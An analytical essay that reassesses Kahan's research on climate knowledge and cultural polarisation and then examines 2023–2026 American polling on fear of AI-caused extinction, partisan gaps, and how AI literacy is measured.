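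Kahan concludes from these patterns that the risk rating, the belief and the political questions all measure one latent variable, which is who a person is. The data don't support a conclusion that strong. A correlation of −0.65 means that political outlook accounts for about 42 percent of the variation in risk ratings (0.65 squared), so more than half has other sources, including random error. The correlation also doesn't show that answers only express politics, since members of the two parties may trust different experts.

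### A climate test for people on both sides

Kahan wrote a nine-item test of what people know about climate science. The test had to account for two problems: respondents might answer to defend their group, or they might go by affective orientation and agree with anything that sounds bad. Earlier surveys had the second problem, since people who knew that burning fossil fuels contributes to warming were also very likely to say, wrongly, that sulfur emissions do.

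To deal with group loyalty, Kahan began most of the items with an attributing clause, "Climate scientists believe that", so a sceptic could give the right answer without endorsing it. He used balanced keying to deal with general alarm, choosing items so that neither constant alarm nor constant dismissal earns a high score. Someone who thinks that warming causes every kind of harm will correctly say that scientists expect coastal floods, but will also wrongly say that they expect more skin cancer.

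He also wrote items with wrong answers that would appeal to people who half knew the subject. The hardest was about the ice at the North Pole. People often hear that melting ice raises sea levels, which is true of ice on land, as in Antarctica. But the North Pole's ice floats, so it already displaces its own weight in water and adds almost nothing to the sea level when it melts.

| What scientists say, according to the item | Correct answer | Share correct | Does the alarming answer earn the point? |
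|---|---|---|---|
| Warming will flood many coastal regions | True | 81% | Yes |
| Which gas raises temperatures | Carbon dioxide | 75% | Yes |
| The 2000s were warmer than the 1990s | True | 69% | Yes |
| Nuclear power contributes to warming | False | 52% | No |
| Warming will have positive as well as negative effects | True | 51% | No |
| Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels will reduce photosynthesis | False | 32% | No |
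| Warming will increase skin cancer | False | 31% | No |
| Warming has already made hurricanes worse and more frequent | False | 21% | No |
| Melting North Pole ice would raise sea levels | False | 14% | No |

All but one of the items had two possible answers, so people guessing at random would be right about half the time. When only 14 percent get a two-answer item right, most of the others must be choosing the wrong answer for a reason.

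The shares in the table add up to an average of 4.26 correct answers out of nine. Guessing would give an average of 4.25, since eight questions had two options and one had four gases to choose from. The average American scored no better than chance overall because widespread errors on the hard questions cancelled out what people knew on the easy ones.

### What Kahan found

People who thought that humans were warming the planet scored no better or worse on the test than people who blamed natural patterns or denied that the planet was warming. In a post for the Cultural Cognition Project, his research group at Yale, Kahan explains that sceptics should do badly if group loyalty confuses people about what scientists have found. If people instead keep track of both what science has found and what their group believes, sceptics could do as well as anyone when the question is plainly about science.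 The result favours the second explanation.

The test also seems to measure real knowledge. Scores correlated at 0.30 with general science comprehension, and they rose with it equally on the political left and right.

However, the highest scorers were the most polarised in their beliefs. Among those who best identified what climate scientists think, liberal Democrats were the most likely to believe in human-caused warming and conservative Republicans the least likely. A conservative Republican could therefore know climate science fairly well, as measured by this test, and still reject its main conclusion.

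Most people on both sides attributed almost any alarming claim to scientists, whether it was true or false. Among people with average test scores, a liberal Democrat had an 80 percent chance of wrongly saying that scientists expect more skin cancer, and a conservative Republican had a 70 percent chance. More than 70 percent of conservative Republicans correctly said that scientists expect coastal floods, but their answers about skin cancer suggest that many would have said yes to any disaster.

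Kahan takes this as evidence that nearly everyone feels dread about global warming, and that this feeling guides their answers. This explanation fits Democrats better than Republicans, who had mostly rated the risk as low. A Republican who thinks climate scientists exaggerate might also say that they expect floods, hurricanes and skin cancer, because he thinks they blame everything on warming. The questions are about what scientists believe, so he can answer this way without feeling any dread himself.

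Some of the errors may also have more specific causes. Tobler, Visschers and Siegrist (2012), in *Consumers’ knowledge about climate change*, note that people often confuse climate change with the loss of the ozone layer. Ozone loss does increase skin cancer, because it lets in more ultraviolet light. A respondent who mixes up the two problems could therefore blame climate change for skin cancer even if she isn't alarmed about climate change.

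Kahan also describes four counties in southeast Florida where people seem to separate practical knowledge from political identity outside a test. Residents were as divided by party over the cause of global warming as other Americans, but they overwhelmingly agreed that local officials should prepare for rising seas. Republican and Democratic commissioners adopted a joint plan with 110 measures. Kahan, who belongs to a team that advises the counties, thinks people were asked during the planning what they knew instead of whose side they were on. However, people whose streets flood can want a sea wall regardless of what they think causes the flooding.

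### Could the choice of items explain the result?

The most surprising of these results is that knowledge and belief showed no link, but this depends on the test being fair to both sides, and the table gives some reason to doubt that it was. A person who always chose the alarming answer would get three of the nine items right, while a person who always chose the reassuring answer would get about six, well above the average of 4.26. Balanced keying should prevent people from scoring this high by always choosing the reassuring answer.

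An imbalance of this kind could hide a difference in knowledge. Suppose all nine items are treated as true or false, and a believer knows the answers to three, one where the alarming answer is right and two where it is wrong. She gives the alarming answer to the other six and gets two of them right, so she scores five. A sceptic knows the answer to one item and tosses a coin for the other eight, getting four right on average. His average score is also five, although she knows three times as many answers.

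Most real sceptics also gave the alarming answers. If they did so 10 percentage points less often than believers, as in the skin cancer figures, they would gain 6 × 0.1 = 0.6 points on the items where the alarming answer is wrong and lose 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 points on the items where it is right. With that net gain of 0.3 points for sceptics, believers could know about a third of an item more without the test showing it. That difference is small, but so are the links between knowledge and belief that other researchers have found.

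The scoring method may add to the problem. In the two-parameter model, a correct answer counts in proportion to the item's discrimination, *a*. An average respondent had about an 85 percent chance of getting the flood item right, and someone in the bottom 1 percent still had a 60 percent chance, which makes *a* about 0.6. For the photosynthesis item, the chance rose from just over 20 percent for an average respondent to over 70 percent for one at the 80th percentile, which makes *a* about 2.7. By these rough calculations, rejecting the false claim about photosynthesis counts more than four times as much as accepting the true one about floods. A high score may therefore reflect a tendency to reject false alarms as much as knowledge of climate science.

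Some individual items also have problems. A well-informed person might reason that any warming strong enough to melt the North Pole's ice would also melt ice on land in Greenland, and answer that sea levels would rise. The answer to the hurricane item is based on the science of 2013, when the UN's climate panel had low confidence that humans had already affected tropical storms. Anyone reusing the item would have to check whether "false" was still the right answer.

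These objections do not apply to some of the evidence for Kahan's view. On the question about which gas raises temperatures, the wrong answers were hydrogen, helium and radon, none of which a sceptic would have a particular reason to choose. Conservative Republicans were as likely as liberal Democrats to choose carbon dioxide. In further data that Kahan posted for the Cultural Cognition Project, believers and disbelievers differed little on many items. It seems safe to conclude that Americans' disagreement about global warming is not caused by one side never having heard what scientists think. But Kahan's stronger claim, that knowledge of climate science is unrelated to belief, rests on nine items that most people could not answer.

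### Knowing the conclusion and knowing the reason

A person can know that scientists attribute global warming to carbon dioxide as an isolated fact, the way she knows the capital of Australia. Kahan accepts that his test is only a prototype and that a proper one would cover more. He argues that it is still useful for citizens to know what scientists think, even if they don't agree. That is reasonable, but it means the test measures what people think scientists have concluded, and understanding usually also requires knowing why scientists concluded it.

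The gap between the two can be very large. Ranney and Clark (2016), in *Climate Change Conceptual Change*, asked 270 park visitors and community college students in San Diego to explain in their own words how global warming works. A good answer would be that sunlight warms the Earth, which gives off the energy as infrared light, and greenhouse gases absorb some of that light, so energy escapes more slowly and the temperature rises.

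None of the 270 people explained the difference between incoming and outgoing light, or correctly mentioned that gases absorb light. Twelve percent mentioned gases trapping heat, and 3 percent named the greenhouse effect. Yet 80 percent accepted that global warming was happening. In Kahan's sample, 75 percent picked carbon dioxide from a list of four gases.

Ranney and Clark criticise researchers who rely on recognition items like that one. A test can miss a relationship between understanding and belief if hardly anyone taking it understands the subject, just as a study of height and basketball would find little if everyone in it were about the same height. Asking for written explanations avoids lucky guesses, but the answers are harder to score, and the format favours people who are used to writing explanations, whatever they know about the climate.

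### Studies in which knowledge predicts belief

Ranney and Clark found little understanding in San Diego, but people who gave better explanations tended to accept more strongly that warming was happening (a correlation of 0.22) and that humans were causing it (0.17). Those correlations account for about 5 and 3 percent of the variation in acceptance, while political outlook accounted for 42 percent of the variation in risk ratings in Kahan's survey.

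The kind of knowledge also matters. Shi, Visschers and colleagues (2016), in *Knowledge as a driver of public perceptions about climate change reassessed*, surveyed people in six countries and measured several kinds of climate knowledge separately. People who knew more about the causes of climate change were more concerned about it, while those who knew more about its physical characteristics were either less concerned or no different. Combining these scores can cancel out the opposite effects and make knowledge look irrelevant.

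Knowledge of the consequences also strongly predicted concern, according to *What makes us care about climate change?* (2016), the university press release on the study. In it, Joseph Arvai, one of the researchers, suggests that technical detail can dampen concern by drawing attention away from the people at risk. But Kahan's warning about affective orientation applies here. If the questions about consequences mostly list real harms, a worried person can get them right by agreeing with every statement that sounds bad, and her concern would then explain her score.

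Arvai also told the University of Michigan that culture played a small role compared with knowledge, and that earlier studies had used American political ideology as a stand-in for culture. Both he and Kahan could be right about the people they surveyed. Climate change is unusually partisan in the United States, so culture should matter less in an average across six countries.

The strongest evidence against a general rule that knowledge and belief are unrelated comes from a test of evolution knowledge. In *No Missing Link*, Weisberg, Landrum and colleagues (2018) gave a nationally representative sample of 1,100 Americans 17 questions about inheritance, variation, natural selection and adaptation. This test also used attributing clauses, so every question was about what scientists think. Its alpha was 0.77 and the highest possible score was 26.

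Most respondents did badly, with 68 percent earning less than 60 percent of the points. At the end, respondents chose one of four accounts of how plants and animals came to exist.

| Chosen account | Average score out of 26 |
|---|---|
| God created them in more or less their current form | 11.8 |
| They developed naturally, with God guiding the process throughout | 12.3 |
| They developed naturally, by processes God set up and then left alone | 14.3 |
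| They developed entirely through natural processes | 15.2 |

The difference between the averages for the first two accounts was not statistically significant, but the other differences were. Knowledge still predicted acceptance after the researchers adjusted for religiosity, political ideology, age, sex and education. Adding knowledge to their model improved its fit to people's answers from 0.38 to 0.43, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

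Knowledge made less difference among more religious people. For people of average religiosity, each extra point on the test multiplied the odds of choosing one of the last two accounts by about 1.17. The published coefficients imply a factor of about 1.27 for people one standard deviation less religious than average, and 1.09 for people one standard deviation more religious. In both groups, people who knew more were more likely to favour evolution, whereas in Kahan's data religious people with more science comprehension were slightly less likely to say that humans had evolved.

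The way Weisberg and colleagues asked about belief probably explains part of this contrast. They asked about plants and animals, which most people take to exclude humans, and they let respondents accept evolution without giving up belief in God. Of the most religious people who also knew a lot about evolution, 79 percent chose the account in which God set up the natural processes and then left them alone. A true-or-false question about human beings doesn't offer that option. Knowledge may affect belief more when people can accept what they have learned without rejecting something they care about.

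However, a single survey can't show whether learning about evolution leads people to accept it or whether people who already accept it are more willing to learn about it. Weisberg and colleagues acknowledge this, and classroom studies have had mixed results.

Experiments on climate change give better evidence about cause and effect. Ranney and Clark questioned people before and after they read a 400-word explanation of the greenhouse effect. In one experiment, with 38 adults from Amazon Mechanical Turk, the average knowledge score rose from 1.9 to 4.8 on a scale from 0 to 9, and was 3.9 about five days later among those who returned. Acceptance of global warming rose from 6.3 to 6.6 on a scale from 1 to 9 and stayed there. According to Taube et al. (2023), researchers have repeatedly found this effect on acceptance.

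Acceptance rose about as much among conservatives in the experiment as among liberals, with a correlation of −0.03 between conservatism and the size of the gain. Ranney and Clark take this as evidence that the text did not polarise people. But with 38 people, the margin of error for that correlation runs from about −0.35 to 0.29, so a moderate difference in either direction is possible. Acceptance also rose by only 0.3 points, far too little to close the gap between the parties.

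In two further experiments, Ranney and Clark replaced the explanation with surprising statistics. People first guessed each number and then saw the true value. Seven representative statistics raised acceptance from 6.4 to 6.8, slightly more than the explanation had, although they contained no information about how warming works. When the researchers instead used accurate but misleading statistics, such as a slight cooling between 1940 and 1975, acceptance fell. Information can therefore change people's beliefs, but it can do so just as readily when it worsens their understanding of the subject.

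## Whether concern about AI catastrophe divides along political and cultural lines

In a September 2026 poll for Politico, 17 percent of Americans who had voted for Donald Trump in 2024 said that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, as did 17 percent of those who had voted for Kamala Harris. Political loyalty seems to affect these answers much less than answers about global warming. But liberals now worry more about extinction by AI than conservatives do, which was not true in 2023. A small gap between parties can also have causes other than a shared understanding of the risk.

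### The Politico poll

Public First, a research firm in London, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) breaks down the answers by how respondents voted in 2024.

| Answer | All adults | Harris voters | Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| There is a significant risk that it will | 20% | 26% | 17% |
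| There is a moderate risk that it will | 26% | 29% | 27% |
| Pause AI development | 48% | 58% | 44% |
| Continue AI development | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Don't know whether to pause or continue | 22% | 13% | 16% |

The first three rows add up to the 63 percent of adults who saw at least a moderate risk. Another 22 percent saw a very small risk or none. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) gives totals for at least a moderate risk of 70 percent among Harris voters and 60 percent among Trump voters. The Blaze's rows add up to 72 and 61 percent, and rounding probably explains most of the difference.

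The gap is about 10 points. If each group had about 700 people, the margin of error for the gap would be about 5 points, so the gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Nearly all of the gap comes from the "significant risk" answer.

The poll's question about a pause included reasons in each answer. According to *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet, people who chose a pause were agreeing that AI was already good enough and that development should stop for now to reduce the risks. People who chose to continue were agreeing that advanced AI could bring important benefits. Someone could therefore choose a pause because they saw no need for a better chatbot, and someone who feared extinction could choose to continue because they hoped for new medicines.

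People who voted for neither candidate seem to have been much less sure about a pause. Overall, 22 percent of the sample said "don't know". If Harris voters, Trump voters and people who voted for neither each made up a third of the sample, about 37 percent of the last group would have said "don't know" (the average of 13, 16 and 37 is 22). Comparing only Harris and Trump voters therefore leaves out many of the people most likely to have no opinion.

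### Which questions about AI divide the parties

The parties differ more on several other questions about AI. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports that in an Associated Press poll released the same week as Politico's, about two-thirds of Democrats were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, compared with about 4 in 10 Republicans. About half of Democrats were that concerned in 2025.

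In October, another AP poll, run with the research centre NORC, found that about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Republicans were also more likely to call economic growth and competition with China highly important, according to Daily Sabah's *Americans across party lines want AI kept under human control*. Yet most people in both parties wanted the government to keep AI under human control, and about 8 in 10 adults called this extremely or very important.

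The parties agree on the danger and on at least one policy goal, keeping AI under human control. They disagree most about the environment and the pace of industry, which Democrats and Republicans argued about long before AI. A Republican who dislikes environmental rules can apply that existing opinion to a data centre. In early 2026, 57 percent of Democrats and 38 percent of Republicans opposed building new data centres in their own area, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026).

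The same survey asked people whether they worried about losing their job or having their hours cut because of AI. Among those who were working, about 51 percent of Democrats and 31 percent of Republicans were very or somewhat worried. This gap was larger than the one between Harris and Trump voters about the end of humanity. It may partly reflect differences in the work Democrats and Republicans do.

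| Question | Groups compared | Left | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans are the main cause of global warming (Kahan, 2014) | Left and right of the average political outlook | 75% | 22% | 53 |
| Highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment (AP, September 2026) | Democrats and Republicans | about 67% | about 40% | about 27 |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC, October 2026) | Democrats and Republicans | about 75% | about 50% | about 25 |
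| Oppose new data centres nearby (Annenberg, early 2026) | Democrats and Republicans | 57% | 38% | 19 |
| Pause AI development (Politico, September 2026) | Harris and Trump voters | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity (Politico, September 2026) | Harris and Trump voters | 70% | 60% | 10 |

A gap can be converted into a correlation, which allows for how common an answer is overall. For two groups of equal size,

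*r* = gap / (2 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))),

where *p* is the share of both groups together who gave the answer. For Politico's question about the risk, *p* is 0.65 and the gap is 0.10, so *r* is about 0.10. For the climate question, *p* is 0.485 and the gap is 0.53, so *r* is about 0.53. Squaring these figures gives the share of variation that politics accounts for, which is about 1 percent for AI and 28 percent for climate. (Kahan's own correlation of −0.65 was for ratings of climate risk, which he measured on a finer scale.) The two surveys divided people by politics in different ways, but that could not explain a difference this large.

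### Is the gap growing?

In 2023, concern about AI catastrophe barely differed by party or ideology. That July, three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans said that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). When YouGov polled people the same year, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, the figure had risen to 61 percent among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44 percent.

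This is the best evidence that AI risk is becoming a partisan subject. Liberals' concern rose by 19 points while conservatives' stayed about the same, leaving a gap of 17 points. That gap corresponds to a correlation of about 0.17, still far below the one for climate change. The gap is larger than in Politico's poll, perhaps because people who call themselves liberal or conservative hold more consistent opinions than people who merely voted for the same candidate.

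General worry about AI has moved similarly. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 survey in which 63 percent of registered voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points from two years earlier. Worry rose by 13 points among liberals, 11 among independents and 10 among Democrats, so it must have risen by much less among Republicans.

Party leaders took clearer sides in 2026. Trump argued that slowing AI development would help China, and Cumhuriyet reports that he described talk of AI getting out of control as part of a conspiracy. Senator Bernie Sanders, who votes with the Democrats, proposed a ban on developing artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). But Republicans also heard warnings from their own side. The day before Politico published its poll, Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and Sanders were the main speakers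 at a Washington event that called for a stronger response to AI.

Voters have not simply followed these leaders. Concern among conservatives did not fall, which suggests that Trump's statements did not persuade his supporters that the danger was invented. Forty-four percent of his voters wanted a pause that he opposed. In May, Politico's *Poll* (2026) had found Trump voters more optimistic about AI than Harris voters but still sceptical about letting the industry develop without government safeguards. Liberals' general worry was already rising by December 2025, so the arguments of September 2026 could not have caused that rise.

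Conservatives' concern might have risen as much as liberals' if Trump had not been so favourable to AI. Liberals may also have come to dislike AI because they associate it with his administration, whose plans for AI favour the industry. National trends can't settle this, because they don't show how opinion would have changed if Trump had called for a pause in AI development. An experiment could help, like the one in which HuffPost and YouGov attributed an invented law to Obama or to Republicans in Congress. Researchers would tell one random group of Trump voters that he opposes a pause, tell another group nothing, and then ask both about the pause and about the risk of catastrophe. If only the answers about the pause differed, his position would be affecting which policy his voters wanted but not their beliefs about the risk.

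### Studies of values

Party is only a rough guide to the values that Douglas, Wildavsky and Kahan had in mind. O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues measured those values more directly in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2023). In May 2021 they surveyed 3,524 American adults, using questions adapted from Kahan's scales for individualism and egalitarianism, and also measured risk aversion and techno-scepticism (a general distrust of new technology). They asked whether AI would benefit the respondent and society, and whether people should use it, manage it carefully and have the government regulate it. None of the main questions was about extinction or loss of control.

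The four values predicted answers fairly well. A statistical model that included them, along with age, education, politics and similar characteristics, explained 26 percent of the variation in how much people thought AI would benefit society, compared with 11 percent without the values. For support for government regulation, the figures were 20 and 8 percent.

Some of this improvement probably comes from asking nearly the same question twice. One item on the techno-scepticism scale was "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable", and a person who agrees with it will naturally expect less good from AI. The scale measures a feeling about technology but doesn't explain where the feeling comes from.

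O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that people with more individualistic values supported AI more, as they do many technologies. People with more egalitarian values also supported it more, although egalitarians are usually warier of new technology. The researchers suggest that egalitarians may have expected automated systems to weaken some social hierarchies. In Kahan's studies, the opposing camps were hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians. Each camp has only one of the two values linked to support for AI, so the effects should partly cancel out and leave the camps closer together than they are on climate change. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues did not test this, because they analysed the two values separately.

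*Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (Castelo and Ward, 2021) found that conservatives were less comfortable with AI than liberals were. In the first study, 400 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk rated how risky it was to rely on AI and how comfortable they would be doing so. After adjustment for age, sex, income and education, each standard deviation of social conservatism predicted 0.13 standard deviations less comfort with AI for medical tasks, 0.19 less for driverless cars and 0.15 less for AI in general.

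Castelo and Ward say their research is about specific uses of AI, not a hypothetical AI with human-like abilities in all areas. However, everyone in that first study had read that AI might become more intelligent than humans, develop its own goals and start to hurt people. Conservatives still didn't rate AI in general as significantly riskier than liberals did. The estimated effect was 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.22 for driverless cars. The question was about relying on AI, so this is only weak evidence about fear of catastrophe, but it fits the small party gaps in the 2023 polls.

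O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also found that in 2021, more conservative people were more hesitant about using AI. By April 2026 the difference had reversed, with 53 percent of Republicans viewing AI favourably and 61 percent of Democrats viewing it unfavourably, according to Fox News' *Meta’s $600B AI investment could reshape jobs and America's workforce* (2026). Castelo and Ward had attributed conservatives' discomfort to a greater sensitivity to threats, but a lasting trait can't explain why Republicans later became more favourable than Democrats. It seems more likely that AI's political associations changed. However, the surveys asked different questions of different samples, and conservatives may still be less willing to trust a machine with a medical diagnosis.

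A study from Taiwan, Wen and Chen's *Understanding public perceptions of revolutionary technology*, came closer to measuring perceived existential risk. It surveyed 502 people in February 2020 and averaged their agreement with three statements: that AI will change humans' standards of living, that it will threaten human society, and that it will challenge the continuity of human society. The last is close to a question about extinction, but people could agree with the first because they expect living standards to improve. Answers to the three statements were consistent with one another (alpha = 0.83). The average was 2.86 out of 5, slightly below the midpoint.

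Wen and Chen conclude that political ideology had a limited influence on people's views of AI's benefits, and that science news and knowledge mattered more. They expect ideology to become more important as AI use spreads. Their sample was unusually well educated (79 percent had at least a bachelor's degree), and Taiwanese politics doesn't divide along the same lines as American politics. Their knowledge test also had a flaw that matters for studying concern about catastrophe. It asked what AI can do at present, and people lost a point if they ticked "take over the world". The scoring was correct in 2020, but someone worried about the future might have ticked the option to express that worry, and so appeared to know less.

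Two American surveys from October 2025 found almost no political difference in general concern about AI. For the University of Wisconsin report *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) asked 2,519 adults how risky AI would be for society. Forty-nine percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans chose one of the two highest answers. The research group Clearer Thinking asked about 16 worries and found political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern, though conservatives worried slightly less about inequality and discrimination.

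These results are hard to reconcile with the Fox News survey of December 2025, in which worry had risen much more among liberals. This may be partly because conservatives started out more uneasy. If so, a larger rise among liberals would have closed that gap before making liberals the more worried group. Neither October survey compares the parties on extinction separately, so neither contradicts YouGov's finding.

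### The missing test

Kahan's theory predicts that the gap between groups will be wider among people who understand more science. This was the pattern on climate change, where the gap reached 77 points among people one standard deviation above average in science comprehension.

Nobody, including the Cultural Cognition Project, seems to have published this test for AI extinction. There also seems to be no published test of whether the gap is wider among people who follow politics closely, as one would expect if voters were learning their position from party leaders. Eom and colleagues report that 48 to 49 percent of people at every education level gave AI's risk to society one of the two highest ratings. But the overall figures would also stay flat if education made Democrats more worried and Republicans less worried by the same amount.

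A poll the size of Politico's would detect the test's result only if the gap widened a lot. Suppose that the poll had about 1,400 Harris and Trump voters and included a science quiz, and that an analyst divided them by vote and by high or low score into four groups of 350. If about 65 percent of people overall saw at least a moderate risk, the margin of error for the *difference* between the high scorers' gap and the low scorers' gap would be

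1.96 × √(4 × 0.65 × 0.35 / 350) ≈ 0.10,

or 10 points. A gap that grew from 5 points among low scorers to 15 among high scorers would only just be detectable. But the poll would easily show whether high scorers were divided by anything like 77 points. An ordinary poll with a short science quiz could therefore find out whether AI already divides well-informed people as climate change does.

A wider gap among high scorers would not prove that they were protecting an identity, since random answers from low scorers or firmer prior beliefs among high scorers could also produce it. Researchers could check for random answers by asking the same people the same questions a month later.

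The nanotechnology experiment is a reason to run the test before the parties are far apart. In it, people from different cultural groups disagreed sharply if they had read the same balanced paragraphs, but agreed if they had not. Public opinion on AI in 2023 may have resembled that of the people who had not read them. Most voters also still give AI low priority, so they have little reason to find out what their party thinks about it. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026, reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), 27 percent thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, but only 6 percent put AI among their two most important issues.

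### Identities other than party

Concern differed more by age than by party in the Wisconsin survey. Fifty-seven percent of people aged 18 to 25 gave one of the two highest ratings for AI's risk to society, compared with 44 percent of people aged 65 and over. The October AP-NORC poll also found more concern among people under 30 than among those aged 60 or older. Young people may be thinking about jobs, since they have more of their working lives ahead of them.

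Women are somewhat more worried than men. In the Wisconsin survey, 51 percent of women and 45 percent of men gave one of the two highest ratings. In Castelo and Ward's first study, women rated the risk of relying on AI in general 7 points higher than men did on a 0-to-100 scale, after adjusting for conservatism and other characteristics. Clearer Thinking found small effects of being a woman and of spirituality, but its full model explained only 8 percent of the variation in concern, so knowing someone's sex, politics and beliefs would hardly help predict how worried they are.

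There is less evidence about religion and occupation. Catholics were among the groups more favourable to AI in the April Fox News poll (52 percent), but that figure does not measure what they expect to happen to humanity.

People with ties to the technology industry might have a reason to play down the danger, or might know more about it. In March 2026, YouGov found that 43 percent of people who had ever worked in the industry were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race and 51 percent were not, compared with 41 and 45 percent of all adults. The main difference was that more of them gave a definite answer. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues looked for self-interest among 425 computing students, most of whom worked in technical fields. The students were much more positive than the public about AI in general but slightly less positive about its use in recommendation systems, where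 the industry has a large commercial interest, so their enthusiasm was not just loyalty to their profession.

Concern differed more by how often people used AI than by any of these identities. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, 63 percent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37 percent of people who never used them. Using a chatbot may have made the idea of a dangerous AI more believable. But people who try new tools may also read more about them, and they tend to be younger.

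### Why agreement between parties is not understanding

Most Democrats and Republicans wrongly thought that climate scientists expect warming to cause skin cancer. Agreement between parties may therefore reflect a shared error, or a shared feeling that makes almost any bad outcome sound plausible.

There is some evidence of such a feeling about AI. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues asked the public about six uses of AI, including medical diagnosis, self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, after describing each use's benefits and dangers in two sentences. Public support was much the same for all six, whereas the computing students' support differed sharply between them. The public may have been applying one general opinion of AI to all six. If people in both parties do the same when asked about extinction, their answers will match. But the survey is from 2021, before most people had used a chatbot,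 and their opinions may be more specific now.

A common source could have the same effect. Politico's pollsters interviewed people just after the heads of several AI companies had called for slower development. About half of respondents thought AI executives sincerely believed their warnings that AI could destroy humanity, while 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing. Voters in both parties could take such a warning seriously without knowing the reasons for it.

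Films are another source that both parties share. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told a reporter covering the AP-NORC poll about *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and said that people relate to it. His main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job. Politico's table would show the same 17 percent of Harris voters and 17 percent of Trump voters expecting AI to destroy humanity whether they had all followed the four-step argument and found it convincing or had all got the idea from the film.

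## What worried and unworried people know about AI and its risks

Two surveys from 2025 seem to conflict on whether people who know more about AI fear it more or less. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, gave 1,000 people a scored quiz and found that those who knew less about AI feared it more. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that those least familiar with AI safety research (the study of how to prevent harm from advanced AI) were the least concerned about catastrophe.

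Both results can be true, because they concern different kinds of knowledge. The quiz covered how AI works and where people use it, while the experts rated how well they knew certain terms, some of which come from the argument that AI is dangerous.

### Four ways of measuring knowledge

The easiest way to measure people's knowledge is to ask them how much they know. Jeffrey Jones, of Oregon Health & Science University, reviewed 39 studies of AI literacy among students in higher education and found that most relied on self-ratings and few used objective tests. Field's experts and the Harvard audience also rated their own knowledge.

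Self-ratings of AI knowledge partly measure confidence. A teacher who strongly agrees with the statement "I can distinguish between AI and non-AI devices" might still get half the devices wrong. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (2026) gave teachers 15 self-rating statements, including this one, and 25 questions with right answers, and found that the two sets of results were poorly aligned.

A factual quiz avoids this problem, although wrong answers don't always show ignorance. In June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT, researchers asked 2,000 American adults which of ten products and services used AI, replacing "AI" with "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics" for some respondents. All ten used AI or machine learning. Zhang and Dafoe reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that 64 percent of those asked about AI chose social robots, 63 percent virtual assistants and 56 percent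 driverless cars. Fewer than half chose Google Search, Google Translate, Facebook's photo tagging, or recommendations from Netflix and Amazon.

Many people may not have known that these services used AI. They may also have stopped thinking of the services as AI once the services became ordinary, which researchers call the AI effect. But some respondents were not paying attention, as only 68 percent of those asked about robotics chose "industrial robots".

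The answers suggest that many Americans in 2018 pictured AI as a machine that talks, drives or flies. Two people can answer a question about extinction differently because one pictures a robot and the other a search engine, even if they agree about both technologies.

The designers of a validated test also check that its items measure one ability, vary in difficulty and are fair to different groups. Hornberger, Bewersdorff and colleagues (2025), in *A multinational assessment of AI literacy among university students*, did this with 1,465 students in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Nearly all of their 30 items had four options. They used item-response theory, with an adjustment for guessing:

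*P* = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))).

A student who knows nothing has a 25 percent chance of answering correctly. A student whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 62.5 percent chance, compared with 50 percent in the version Kahan used.

The fourth method is to ask people to explain the subject in their own words, as Ranney and Clark did with global warming. In August 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 American adults to define AI and then to say which type had first come to mind. Only 13 percent said text generation tools, although ChatGPT had been in the news for months. However, people may leave out things they know.

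| Method | Sample item | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | "I can distinguish between AI and non-AI devices." | Whether the person really can |
| Factual quiz | "How do supervised machine learning algorithms learn?" (from labelled data) | Whether the person can use the fact, or only guessed it |
| Validated test | A question about training data and test data | Any subject the designers left out |
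| Own words | "How would you define artificial intelligence (AI)?" | Knowledge that people don't mention or can't express |

### What AI-literacy tests leave out

AI-literacy tests cover very little about catastrophic risk. Hornberger and colleagues based theirs on a widely used list of 17 competencies, and most of the test's items are about what AI is and how machine learning works. Four items deal with ethics, labeled "black box", "societal challenges", "risks of AI" and "legal challenges". Extinction and loss of control do not appear in any of the 30 item labels.

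The same group later cut the test to ten items that students can finish in under five minutes. Hornberger, Bewersdorff and colleagues reported in *Development and validation of a short AI literacy test (AILIT-S)* that scores on the short version correlated at 0.91 with scores on the longer one. They kept the item on AI's risks, but one item can't show whether someone understands a four-step argument.

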